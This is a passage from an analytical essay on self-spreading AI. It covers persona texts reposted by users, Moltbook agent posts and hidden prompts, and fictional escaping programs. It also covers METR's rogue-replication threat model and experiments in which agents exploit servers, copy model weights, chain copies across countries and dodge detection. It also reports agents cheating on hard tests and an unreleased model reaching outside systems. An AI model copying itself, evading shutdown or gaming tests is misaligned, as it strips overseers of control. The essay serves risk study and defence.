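One reader replied to the essay by objecting to the comparison with parasites. The reader likened it to describing Christianity as an infectious kind of text, and churches as places where hosts gather to read it aloud, without mentioning that Christians believe it is true. On this view, users who think a conscious being needs help post its messages out of misguided altruism, which needs no special explanation. Another reader answered that claims of consciousness help a persona spread whether or not they are true. Both can be right, but the first reader's point matters more for prediction, because nobody can tell in advance which texts people will repost without knowing why people find them convincing.

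*Persona Parasitology* examines what the comparison with parasites would predict if taken seriously. One plausible prediction is that the most harmful personas would spread poorly, since a user who becomes too ill to post can't pass on a seed. Testing this would require records of which seeds people reposted and what happened to those people afterwards.

Most of the personas also depended on one company's model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Posts about them became less common in August 2025, when OpenAI retired the model. Users protested, and OpenAI brought it back within days. Lopez expected the personas to survive anyway on open-weight models, which no company can withdraw.

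### What agents and their owners posted on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, seemed like a place to watch ideas spread among agents without people doing the copying. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports that after 61 days the site listed 2.36 million posts and 14.3 million comments. Agents called their owners "my human" and wrote at length about their own identity and consciousness, which many observers took as a sign of a new machine culture.

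An early study, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), assumed that every participant was an agent. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers Moltbook's first three and a half days, found that activity was concentrated in a few accounts and that short chains of contacts linked most of the others. Its author was more cautious, warning that these patterns appear in many kinds of network and that people or simple bots could have written some of the posts. At first, the site had no way to check whether an account belonged to an agent.

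Owners shaped even the real agents by writing text files that set each agent's personality, beliefs and posting habits, and copying those files to another machine is one way to move an agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) therefore compares the agents to programmable personas. An agent that announces its own awakening may be following instructions in such a file. People also got around the site's checks to post spam and hidden prompts aimed at agents. A hidden prompt becomes a worm only if the agents that read it post it again.

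*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish agents acting on their own from agents steered by people. An agent running on a schedule posts at regular intervals, which become irregular when a person keeps stepping in. An interruption that forced accounts to log in again affected the two groups differently, which gave a partial check on the method. The study traced the famous posts about AI consciousness to accounts with clear signs of human involvement.

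The agents that seemed to run by themselves were poor at spreading anything. When one commented on another's post, the other almost never reciprocated, and such exchanges were 23 times rarer than in human social networks. Threads also faded quickly. Threads that people started drew more interest at first, but it halved with every 0.58 levels of reply, compared with 0.72 for threads that agents started. At those rates, only about 9% and 15% would be left two levels down. An idea can spread by itself only if each post produces more than one new post on average, and posts in these threads produced fewer.

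A few accounts produced much of the talk about identity, according to *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026). The busiest posted 6,384 times in 15 days, about once every three and a half minutes, which implies automation. A program that posts this often can make a theme common even if no other agent copies it. The study also had no comparable set of human posts, so it can't show that the pattern is specific to AI.

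Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that agents develop and spread beliefs of their own, and better evidence that a few people can use agents to make a belief look widespread.

### How far chatbots change people's minds

Text that spreads through assistants could change a culture only if it also changed the people who use them. In experiments, conversations with chatbots have shifted people's opinions. But when a chatbot argues openly, the person can question the argument.

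A hidden prompt in an email assistant would have fewer opportunities to persuade the assistant's user. It could influence them only when a relevant subject came up, and it would have to be subtle enough to go unnoticed. An attacker could make the assistant argue openly instead, but then users could complain and the company could look for the cause.

Even a slight influence could matter if it reached enough people. For example, a prompt that shifted a whole population's opinion by one percentage point could decide a close vote. The people in Lopez's cases were probably easier to influence, because they sought out a persona, trusted it and kept talking with it. Their conversations were closer to open persuasion of a willing listener.

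For a belief to spread by itself, people persuaded by a chatbot must then persuade others. If converts persuade one listener in 20, for example, the belief grows only if the average convert talks to more than 20 people who don't already hold it. A chatbot could help converts persuade a larger share of their listeners by writing the arguments for them, and the belief could then grow even if each convert talked to fewer people.

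A company that changes the model behind a popular chatbot reaches all its users at once, without anyone forwarding anything. This may be a greater danger to culture than self-reproducing text. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of influence from AI systems that produce most news and entertainment. A filter against copied prompts wouldn't stop it, because the text wouldn't have to copy itself.

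## AI systems that copy themselves to escape shutdown

OpenAI was able to withdraw GPT-4o in August 2025 because only the company and its partners had the weights. If the model had copied its weights to other people's computers and started running there, shutting down all of OpenAI's servers would not have stopped it.

### P-1 and the Blight

Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) is about a program that copies itself to escape shutdown. In 1974 a student named Gregory Burgess writes it to gain access to IBM mainframes, the large shared computers of the time. The program follows any communications link to another computer, tries to get in, and learns from its failures. When it succeeds, it installs a copy of itself with everything it has learned. The university detects the first version and expels Burgess. He rents time on commercial computers, adds features for avoiding detection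 and tries again. This time the program spreads, so he sends a second program to kill it. When it stops answering him, he assumes it is gone.

Three years later the program, called P-1, contacts Burgess at work. It now occupies almost every mainframe in the United States. These machines, about 20,000 in all, have less memory combined than a single phone has today. P-1 has become conscious and speaks fluent English. It explains that Burgess had given it two basic aims, to find more computers and to avoid detection, and that these worked like hunger and fear.

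P-1 then becomes less protected by moving towards a single site. It becomes the security monitor of a guarded military computing centre and kills an investigator by altering a flight controller's screen. When the army attacks the centre, P-1 tries to leave over microwave links, but soldiers destroy the antennas. Explosions destroy the building and everything in it. Months later, Burgess's widow types "p 1" on a terminal at his old university and gets the reply "cool it" in Pig Latin.

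In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), researchers exploring a data archive unknowingly wake a superintelligence, later known as the Blight. It takes over their laboratory, then their home civilisation and several others, and controls the inhabitants as well as the machines. Physical laws in the novel vary across the galaxy, and advanced AI can't work in a region called the Slow Zone. The heroes defeat the Blight by extending the Slow Zone outward by thousands of light years, which also kills trillions and wrecks thousands of civilisations that depended on the same kind of technology.

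Both novels assume that once a program has copied itself, shutting down one machine no longer stops it. People can then look for every copy, which fails against P-1, or shut down everything the copies might run on, which harms far more than the Blight's hosts. The officials in *The Shockwave Rider* had the same two choices. In Vinge's novel, an inactive stored copy is also dangerous, because the Blight lay dormant in an archive until someone opened it.

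Neither program has to pay for its computers. Sheldon (2015), who knew one 1970s mainframe system well, recalled in *Fiction->History* finding P-1 too far-fetched. The networking seemed reasonable, but Sheldon couldn't believe in the "armies of system administrators that never cross-checked anything" and approved bills without thinking. The Morris worm later showed that administrators could miss a great deal, but the point about bills still holds, because whoever pays for computing time may eventually ask what it was for.

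### Autonomous replication and adaptation

Researchers have split this kind of escape into abilities they can test. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called the combination autonomous replication and adaptation. Most of them worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. By their definition, an AI system is capable of it to the extent that it can do all of these things by itself:

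- earn an income, whether by honest work or by crime;
- turn that income, or anything else it controls, into extra computing power;
- install its weights and harness on new machines, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The last ability is the main difference between such an agent and a worm like Code Red, which had no way into a patched machine. An agent that noticed it was failing could look for a different flaw, or rent a computer instead of breaking into one.

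The definition doesn't require an agent to steal its own weights or break out of its developer's systems, although this is what people usually picture. Kinniment and colleagues left out this requirement so that the threshold would still be useful after a leak. Once thieves have copied the weights, it no longer matters whether the model could have escaped on its own. The same is true once a developer publishes a model's weights.

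Their main concern was that replication makes a model's effects hard to predict. A developer can test what one copy does in a few hours. If copies are multiplying outside anyone's control, the developer has to consider what thousands or millions of them could do over several years. The copies could spend money to run faster, write themselves a better harness, train themselves further in a dangerous subject such as the design of biological weapons, or possibly train a more capable successor. Even simple crimes such as blackmail could do serious harm at that scale.

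This is a good argument for caution, but the items on the list differ a lot in difficulty. Blackmail requires little more than running a copy. Training a more capable successor normally takes thousands of processors for months, and a hidden population would struggle to gather that many in one place unnoticed. The agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested in 2023 could do neither.

METR developed the idea further in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's work as treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. To last, a population of such agents would have to obtain model weights, find machines to run them on, pay for those machines or hijack them, and survive attempts to remove it.

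### Weights, hardware and money

A model's weights are hard to obtain if a company guards them on its own servers, but anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed models, so a rogue population would probably start with a model less capable than the ones defenders can use.

An agent also needs hardware. The most capable models may require specialised equipment, but Air and colleagues used smaller open-weight models that ran on one data-centre processor, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. A larger model needed two newer processors, at $5 to $8 an hour. An agent could avoid the rent by breaking into a suitable machine, and some agents have done so in tests. However, only a small share of publicly accessible servers have suitable processors, and an owner who has paid for one is likely to notice when someone else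 is using it.

An agent that rents has to earn its keep. A simple model shows what this involves. Let w be what an agent earns per hour, c the hourly rent and K the cost of starting another copy. Then:

new copies per agent per hour = (w − c) / K

Suppose the rent is $1.50 an hour, an agent earns $3, and a new copy needs a month's rent in advance, or $1,080. Each agent then saves $1.50 an hour and can pay for one new copy every 30 days. If the agents pool their savings, their number doubles about every three weeks and grows a thousandfold in seven months. If earnings fall to $1.65 an hour, the doubling time rises to about seven months. If earnings fall below $1.50, the agents can't pay the rent and the population dies out.

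Total cost also limits growth. At $1.50 an hour, a machine costs $13,140 a year, so a thousand would cost about $13 million and a million about $13 billion. For comparison, victims reported about $16.6 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI in 2024. A thousand agents could therefore cover their costs with less than 0.1% of that amount, while a million would need to take most of it or earn a similar sum legally. Running several agents on each machine would lower the cost per agent, but the money would still have to come from customers or victims.

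There is little evidence that agents can earn this much. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, describes people letting agents try to support themselves through prediction markets, small freelance jobs, new cryptocurrency tokens and job applications. Many of these attempts failed. Some succeeded, but the hype made it hard to tell how many.

### Agents that copy only their personality

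An agent can avoid most of the hardware cost by copying itself without its model's weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* is about agents built with OpenClaw, a free program that became very popular in early 2026 and ran many of the agents on Moltbook. OpenClaw supplies the harness, and the agent rents its model from a company over the internet. A few personality files, totaling about 50 kilobytes of text (roughly 8,000 words), distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another.

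The essay gives a harmless example. Alice creates an agent named BobClaw and tells it to make a copy of itself. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her account at a hosting company to rent a small server, installs OpenClaw there, copies over its own personality files and starts the new agent. There are now two BobClaws with the same character and aims. This would be worrying if nobody had asked for the copy, or if Alice had stopped paying attention and the copies kept making more copies.

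Copying the agent's files takes about a second on a slow home connection. On the same connection, copying the 119 gigabytes of weights of the largest model that Air and colleagues copied would take more than a day. A small server is also cheap, and some hosting companies offer one free. The agent still has to pay to use its model and depends on whoever runs it.

| What spreads | Size | What each copy needs | What can stop many copies at once |
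|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 376 bytes | A computer with one particular flaw | A patch, if owners install it |
| An agent that copies its personality | About 50 kilobytes | A small server and access to a model | The model's provider, until the agent changes providers |
| An agent that copies its weights | Often more than 100 gigabytes | A server with powerful AI processors | No single company |

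The essay lists four ways to shut such agents down:

- The hosting company can switch off the server. This works well if the company can identify it, but an agent that quietly sends requests to a model looks like many ordinary web services.
- The model's provider can refuse its requests. The agent can then switch to another provider or disguise its requests.
- Banks and card companies can block its payments. Cryptocurrency is harder to block.
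- Security researchers can use flaws in the agent's own software against it, at least until someone fixes them.

Refusing requests was a strong defence when the essay appeared, because only the most capable models could keep an agent working for long, and only a few companies ran them. This defence gets weaker as open-weight models improve, because any business with enough hardware can rent them out, and some will do little to check their customers.

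A project called Moltbunker claimed to let agents bypass the hosting companies too, through a network of machines on which agents could start copies of themselves without anyone's permission. According to the essay, Moltbunker is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but a working version could plausibly appear within a year.

The essay predicts that personality copying will lead to scams, spam and wasted computing power, which is closer to the harm done by computer viruses than by the Blight. It describes weight-copying agents as far more dangerous, since a model able to escape with its own weights would have to be very capable. It also predicts that personality copying will become a problem sooner, because it takes less skill. A personality of a few thousand words is also easy to change, so these agents could evolve as the instructions in the arithmetic market did.

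### Why an AI would copy itself

P-1 sought out computers because Burgess told it to. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system could develop this aim without being given it, because an agent with almost any long-term goal will do better if it keeps running and controls more resources. If it expects someone to switch it off before it finishes, a copy elsewhere helps it reach its goal.

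Air and colleagues add that companies are training models to work for longer with less supervision, which makes the argument more relevant. *Landmark new METR report*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes another effect of training. Companies reward models for solving problems by any means they can find, and METR saw agents cheat routinely on its hardest tests. An agent with this habit might take extra computing power to complete a hard task, even if it has no goal of surviving.

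The argument is weaker for an agent with a short task, because a copy takes time to set up and may attract attention. Even when copying would be useful, a system may not be inclined to do it. Air and colleagues acknowledge that current systems may have no aims that carry over from one session to the next, and the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests by the end of 2025.

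The motive can also come from a person instead of the model. Criminals and governments already release worms, and an agent that can adapt would be more useful to them. Others may release agents out of curiosity or conviction. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions a developer who wanted to release self-replicating agents because the idea was exciting, and went ahead although Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued against it. Programmers have written viruses for similar reasons for decades, so the first population of rogue agents seems more likely to start with a person's decision than with a model's. The agents may later behave in ways that person didn't want, just as P-1 ignored the program that Burgess sent to kill it.

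### Whether defenders could keep up

If each renting agent can pay for one new copy every 30 days, defenders can shrink the population by removing agents in less than 30 days on average. This is much easier than shrinking Slammer's population, which would have required removing the average copy in less than 12 seconds. Every rented machine also has a bill, a customer record and an owner who can switch it off.

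Agents that break into machines could multiply much faster. In tests by Air and colleagues, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while the security firm Mandiant estimates that the median company takes ten days to detect an intruder. But an agent that doubled every hour would run out of suitable machines within a day or two, so the number of such machines matters more than how fast it copies itself. That number is small now, but it will grow as companies install more AI processors and as smaller models become good enough to run on ordinary gaming computers.

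A copy is in some ways easy to notice, because making it involves moving a very large file and running it keeps expensive processors busy. But companies that work with AI move such files every day. The agents in the tests also varied how they transferred the weights and set up each copy, so a search for one fixed pattern would miss many copies.

Defenders don't always win even against ordinary malware. In 2021, police and prosecutors in eight countries made arrests and seized the servers behind Emotet, a program that criminals used to get into company networks. Emotet was spreading again within a year. It could return only because people still had the program and wanted to use it, but an AI agent might not need such people. Defenders can use AI too, though, and theirs can run openly on the best hardware. The outcome probably depends on how early they act. Hosting companies could deal with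 a few dozen agents on rented servers in an afternoon, once they knew what to look for.

### Whether independent agents would trade honestly

Escaped agents would perhaps have good reason to behave well. Fraud attracts police and makes banks close accounts, whereas a reliable translator or programmer gets repeat customers. A hosting company has little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time and causes no complaints. If most escaped agents behaved well for these reasons, they would resemble a large number of cheap freelancers, and people might welcome them.

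A rogue agent that does legitimate work has to compete with honest companies, which can run the same open-weight model on the same hardware and can also sign contracts, hold a bank account and offer refunds. The agent has the added cost of hiding. By Hanson's argument, competition would push the price of the work towards the cost of running a copy, leaving the agent little or nothing to spend on new ones. Crime can pay better because honest companies stay out of it. Agents willing to steal would then pay for more copies than those that weren't, and would make up a growing share of the population, even if most agents had started out honest.

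Fraud might not stay profitable either, since criminals can run the same models and would compete with the agents. Some agents might survive on donations or on customers who enjoy dealing with an independent AI. Even if all the agents obeyed the law, a large population of them without owners would raise the same problems of work and ownership as Hanson's copies, and a government that wanted to limit their number would have no owner to deal with.

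### Why Anthropic and OpenAI changed their thresholds

Large AI companies publish policies on which abilities would lead them to protect a model more carefully. Self-replication used to be prominent in these policies.

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, treated early signs of autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards that includes better protection against theft of the model's weights. In October 2024 the company changed the trigger into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would no longer have to apply them automatically.

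Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the checkpoint at the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The checkpoint was meant to give early warning of more serious abilities, such as earning money and using it to run copies in "large-scale, hard-to-shut-down operations", which is close to the danger METR described. By late 2026, the best models often finished software tasks of a day or more.

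Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and dropped replication from the thresholds. The July edition (2026) has four thresholds: two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could sabotage important work, and the automation of research. Replication alone no longer triggers anything under the policy, though an agent that copied itself might still be covered by the sabotage threshold or the company's regular risk reports.

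According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic had included the trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It made the 2024 change because it had since concluded that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, didn't call for ASL-3. The changelog doesn't give a separate reason for the removal in 2026, but Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because one company can't make AI safe by holding back while others go ahead. It now separates what it promises to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

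Critics objected to the change in 2024. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a response on the discussion forum LessWrong, complains that the company "downgraded" replication without explaining why. The complaint is partly fair, because the changelog does give an explanation, but only as a conclusion with no analysis behind it. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that the new policy mentioned replication only in a parenthesis and didn't discuss self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's servers. The older policy's aim of "containment" covered escape by the model as well as theft by outsiders, whereas the new policy was about security against theft.

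Outsiders stealing a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out are different dangers, though the same security measures can help with both. An outsider has to gain access, but a model that helps run the company's systems may already be able to reach where its weights are stored. A policy written to stop outside thieves might not cover that case.

OpenAI took a similar step. Its earlier framework tracked "model autonomy" as one category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split this into three. It tracks self-improvement, which means that a model crossing a set level must have certain safeguards. The other two parts, replication and the ability to carry out long tasks without direction, became research categories, which the company studies without setting such levels. The framework lists five conditions for tracking a danger:

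- there is a plausible way for it to cause severe harm;
- tests can measure the ability behind it;
- the harm could be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- people couldn't have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021;
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to undo.

OpenAI said it made the change because its account of how replication would lead to severe harm wasn't mature enough yet. The announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, says that the research categories could pose severe risks and that the company is developing tests for them. OpenAI plans to track replication again if the evidence becomes strong enough.

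The reason is easier to accept for replication than it might be for other dangers, because the harm depends so much on what the copies do afterwards. A thousand agents running small scams would be far below OpenAI's level for severe harm. The framework also counts replication only when an agent could cause severe harm without the abilities in the other categories. An agent that spread by breaking into computers would therefore fall largely under cybersecurity, which OpenAI does track. But the fifth condition seems to fit replication well, because if nobody can recall the copies, waiting for clear evidence of harm could mean acting too late.

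Air and colleagues note that a model's ability to replicate itself no longer determines whether either company can release it. They published this while their own tests were showing rapid gains in that ability. OpenAI may yet change its position. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal security test. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of that kind, tightened the limits on what its research systems could reach and began preparing another version of the framework.

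Thresholds of this kind, however well worded, can only keep a careful company's own model from being the source of a population of rogue agents. Such a population needs only one suitable model, and that model will come from whichever developer takes the least care or publishes its weights.

### Laws and proposed bans

Since one careless developer would be enough, some researchers want a rule for everyone. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed several "red lines" for AI, one of which was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This goes further than the Asilomar principle, which asked for strict control of such systems but didn't rule them out.

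Laws so far treat copying mostly as part of a wider danger, loss of control. The EU's AI Act mentions the risk of models "making copies of themselves" in a recital, an introductory passage that explains the law but creates no duty. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the EU's rules and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, defines loss of control as being unable to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The definition includes a model that evades its developer's controls, and one that acts on its own in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

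The framework has three tiers for this danger. A model in the highest tier can outperform leading experts, avoid detection while it carries out long plans, and "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". That is a fair description of P-1. But a much less capable agent could copy itself and fund itself through fraud without reaching this tier. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement.

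The framework also measures severe harm partly by the size of single incidents, with examples of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This suits an explosion or an attack on a power grid. But a population of agents that stole $1,000 from each of two million people would do $2 billion in damage without any single incident coming close to those examples.

A ban on unapproved copying would have to define approval. Owners of cloud services and coding agents approve new instances in general, not each one. Requiring approval for every copy would forbid useful software, but accepting general approval would let an owner give an agent permission once and forget about it. One compromise would be to limit the number of copies and make a named person responsible for shutting them all down. The Xerox worm eventually had a similar limit, in addition to its stop message.

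A ban would bind developers and users but have no effect on an agent that was already loose. *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends preparing the businesses such an agent would depend on. Hosting companies could look for servers that constantly send requests to AI models, model providers could learn to recognise and block requests from these agents, and financial companies could check more carefully who controls an account. Each measure would also catch some legitimate agents, because they send the same kinds of requests and pay for the same services.

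## What AI systems have done in replication tests

Nobody has documented an AI system that escaped and went on copying itself. Most evidence about the danger comes from experiments in closed networks. These measure capability, which is whether a system can copy itself when told to, and propensity, which is whether it tries to without being asked. An AI worm released by a criminal needs only capability, because the criminal gives the order, but a system that escapes on its own initiative needs both.

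Most experiments have measured capability, which is easier to test. The researcher asks for a copy and sees whether one appears.

### Tests of separate steps

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover four steps: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of the system that holds them, starting a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running for a long time. The five leading models they tested completed many of the tasks but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the five was a credible threat.

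The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups. The scoring was lenient, since one success in ten attempts was enough to pass a task. A model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would pass about half the time, if the attempts were independent. Counting the best of ten makes sense for a dangerous ability, because a real agent could also try again. But RepliBench tested the steps separately, and an agent that has to complete a long sequence can fail at any step. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each of ten steps would finish about one run in nine.

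SOCK, another 2025 benchmark, also tested whether a copy could persist and replicate in different computing environments. The models had difficulty with its five tasks, partly because they lost track of earlier steps and coordinated poorly with other agents.

Both sets of results are now mainly of historical interest. By the AI Security Institute's measure, the success rate at replication rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and models have improved a lot since then.

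A group at Fudan University in Shanghai had already joined some of the steps together. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a discussion of their first paper, reports that two open-weight models made running copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, although neither was among the most capable models of the time. It also mentions gaps in the statistics. The copies ran on a separate file system, and the models didn't have to break into anything to put them there. In later work by the group, a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) succeeded in 70% of trials. It too had direct access to the place where the copy would go, so the task was much like installing software on an unlocked machine.

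### Breaking in and installing a copy

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the break-in and the copying in a single test. An agent started on one machine, and a second machine ran a web application that the researchers had written with a deliberate weakness. The agent had to find the weakness, take control of the second machine, copy a model and its harness onto it, and start them. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

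The researchers helped the agent by giving it the target's address and telling it to break in and make the copy. For the open-weight models, a second agent took over after the break-in so that the first didn't run out of working memory. Claude and GPT models couldn't reach their own weights, which stay on their companies' servers, so they copied Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Model | Runs | Took control of target | Copied the weights | Copy responded |
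|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

OpenAI's models improved too. GPT-5, from August 2025, failed in all 47 runs, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, succeeded in 12 of 36.

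With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and from 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6. These ranges are far apart, so chance can't explain the improvement.

The rise from 6% to 81% came almost entirely from skill at installing large, awkward software, not from better hacking. Opus 4 took control of the target every time, but it usually failed to move the 119-gigabyte file of weights, and the model it installed seldom ran. Opus 4.5 usually moved the file but then couldn't get the model to respond. Opus 4.6 could generally do both. Companies have good reason to train this skill, because customers want agents that can set up their servers. The Qwen models had more trouble breaking in, so they could still improve at both the break-in and the installation.

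The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs. Counting those refusals, it produced a copy in only 15% of runs. Leaving out refusals is fair for open-weight models, since anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. A closed model's refusals are a more serious obstacle, because its users can't retrain it without the company's cooperation.

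Self-replication is worrying when each copy can make another. To test this outside a single laboratory server, Air and colleagues rented four machines from cloud companies and gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the first, in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made another in India. Each target had a different weakness, and nobody intervened. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each. Air and colleagues then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

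One chain can't show how often chains would succeed. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% at the first machine, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, though the targets differed. Even so, an agent that succeeds one time in three and takes an hour per attempt would make a copy every three hours on average, which is fast enough to be dangerous. But each failed attempt also gives defenders a chance to detect it.

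In some runs the agent avoided moving the weights. Without being prompted, it worked out that the model was available on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, and downloaded it from there. A company that watched only for large files leaving its network would miss a copy made this way.

Most criticism has been about the targets. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly objected that the test environments were poorly defended. Air and colleagues acknowledge much of this. Each target had one easy weakness, lacked the usual protective software, and stored login details where a real application rarely would. The agents also didn't have to search for targets. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable servers with the right processors is probably the main obstacle to replication on the open internet.

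Given these objections, the success rates are a poor guide to what would happen on a defended network. The objections matter less for the trend in Claude's results, because better security against break-ins doesn't make the model harder to install once an agent has broken in.

### A worm that adapts to each target

A single patch worked against every copy of the Code Red worm. In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, described a worm that instead examines each machine and works out a way in. If the owner fixes one weakness, the worm may just try another.

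The team, mostly from the University of Toronto, used an open-weight model that runs on one graphics processor, the kind of chip that most AI models need. The worm ran the model on machines it found with such a processor. On other devices, such as cameras and ordinary laptops, it installed a small agent that sent questions to the machines running the model. This weakens the objection that few computers can host an AI worm, since most of its hosts don't need to run the model. And because the worm runs its own copies of the model, no AI company can cut off its access.

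Guan and colleagues released the worm in an isolated virtual network of Linux computers, Windows computers and smaller connected devices. The machines had weaknesses common in companies, including unpatched software and reused passwords. The worm reached half the network in about five days. It was slow because each target took hundreds of requests to the model, whereas Slammer could infect a host with one message. Even so, five days is half the time that Mandiant estimates the median company takes to detect an intruder.

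The worm could exploit a newly published flaw within hours, so it did not need secret ones. This is serious because people are slow to install patches.

The test conditions favoured the worm. The network was flat, meaning that an infected machine could reach any other. Guan and colleagues say that even basic division of the network into sections would have substantially limited the spread. Nobody was trying to find the worm, either. They deliberately gave it no means of concealment, and it left regular traces that monitoring software could look for. A criminal would presumably try to build a worm that left fewer traces.

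Guan and colleagues haven't published their code, the model's name or much of the design. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes their result harder to check than that of Palisade, which has made its code and records public.

### Fifteen television boxes

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether AI replication needs expensive processors. Both work at Anthropic, which published the study on 12 October. From three experiments, each covering part of the process, they concluded that small models may be months away from being able to spread across cheap household devices.

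In the first experiment, researchers connected 15 off-brand Android television boxes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, gives the price as about $55 each, so all 15 cost roughly $825. No single box had enough memory for the model, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, so each ran a small piece of it. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second.

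At that speed, a reply of 500 tokens takes 21 minutes. If taking over one more device requires 300 such replies, in line with the hundreds of requests that the Toronto worm needed, the boxes would take about four and a half days to do it. This is consistent with Zhou and Freeman, who expect the number of copies to double within days.

Criminals already control many such boxes. A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), describes the study's comparison with Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly television boxes and routers. In groups of 15, these devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model. Together they would have about as much computing power as 40 H100s, the data-centre processors that Palisade rented in pairs for $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, 40 would cost $100 to $160 an hour. Hijacking two million devices is therefore a very inefficient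 way to obtain computing power, but they would appeal to a rogue agent because no company can switch them all off.

The second experiment tested whether a small model could get an AI system running on unfamiliar hardware. A 9-billion-parameter model succeeded on eight of nine types of machine, which included a small development board, a Mac and a gaming computer. When an installation failed, the model could read the error message and try something else. It installed a different model of similar size, so this experiment too tested installation, not literal self-copying.

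Zhou and Freeman also let models leave notes for later copies. Success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The notes are a simple form of inheritance, since they give a copy what earlier copies learned without changing its weights. Ryan's P-1 spread in the same way, by passing on the results of its failures.

The third experiment came closest to a complete worm. An agent on a closed network of eight cloud computers imitating Android devices had to find the other machines, transfer itself and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. None of the other open-weight models that Zhou and Freeman tested completed every step.

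The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) sets out the limits that Zhou and Freeman acknowledge. The imitation devices accepted commands without a login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on success in the real world. GLM-5.2 was also too large to run on the devices, so it directed the copying from a separate server and spread an 8-billion-parameter model rather than itself. Switching off that one server would presumably have stopped the worm, whereas a true AI replicator is supposed to survive the loss of any single machine.

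The loudest critic was Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system. Nolan reports that Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents were explicitly told to spread, and that the targets were open. He concluded that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still hadn't demonstrated its headline claim.

Kurtzer is right about the headline if it means a model that copies itself and needs nothing else. Zhou and Freeman had already conceded this. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The charge that they designed the test so that models would pass is less convincing, because nearly every open-weight model they tried failed. The open targets are also more realistic than they sound, since whoever built Kimwolf found two million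 real devices to take over.

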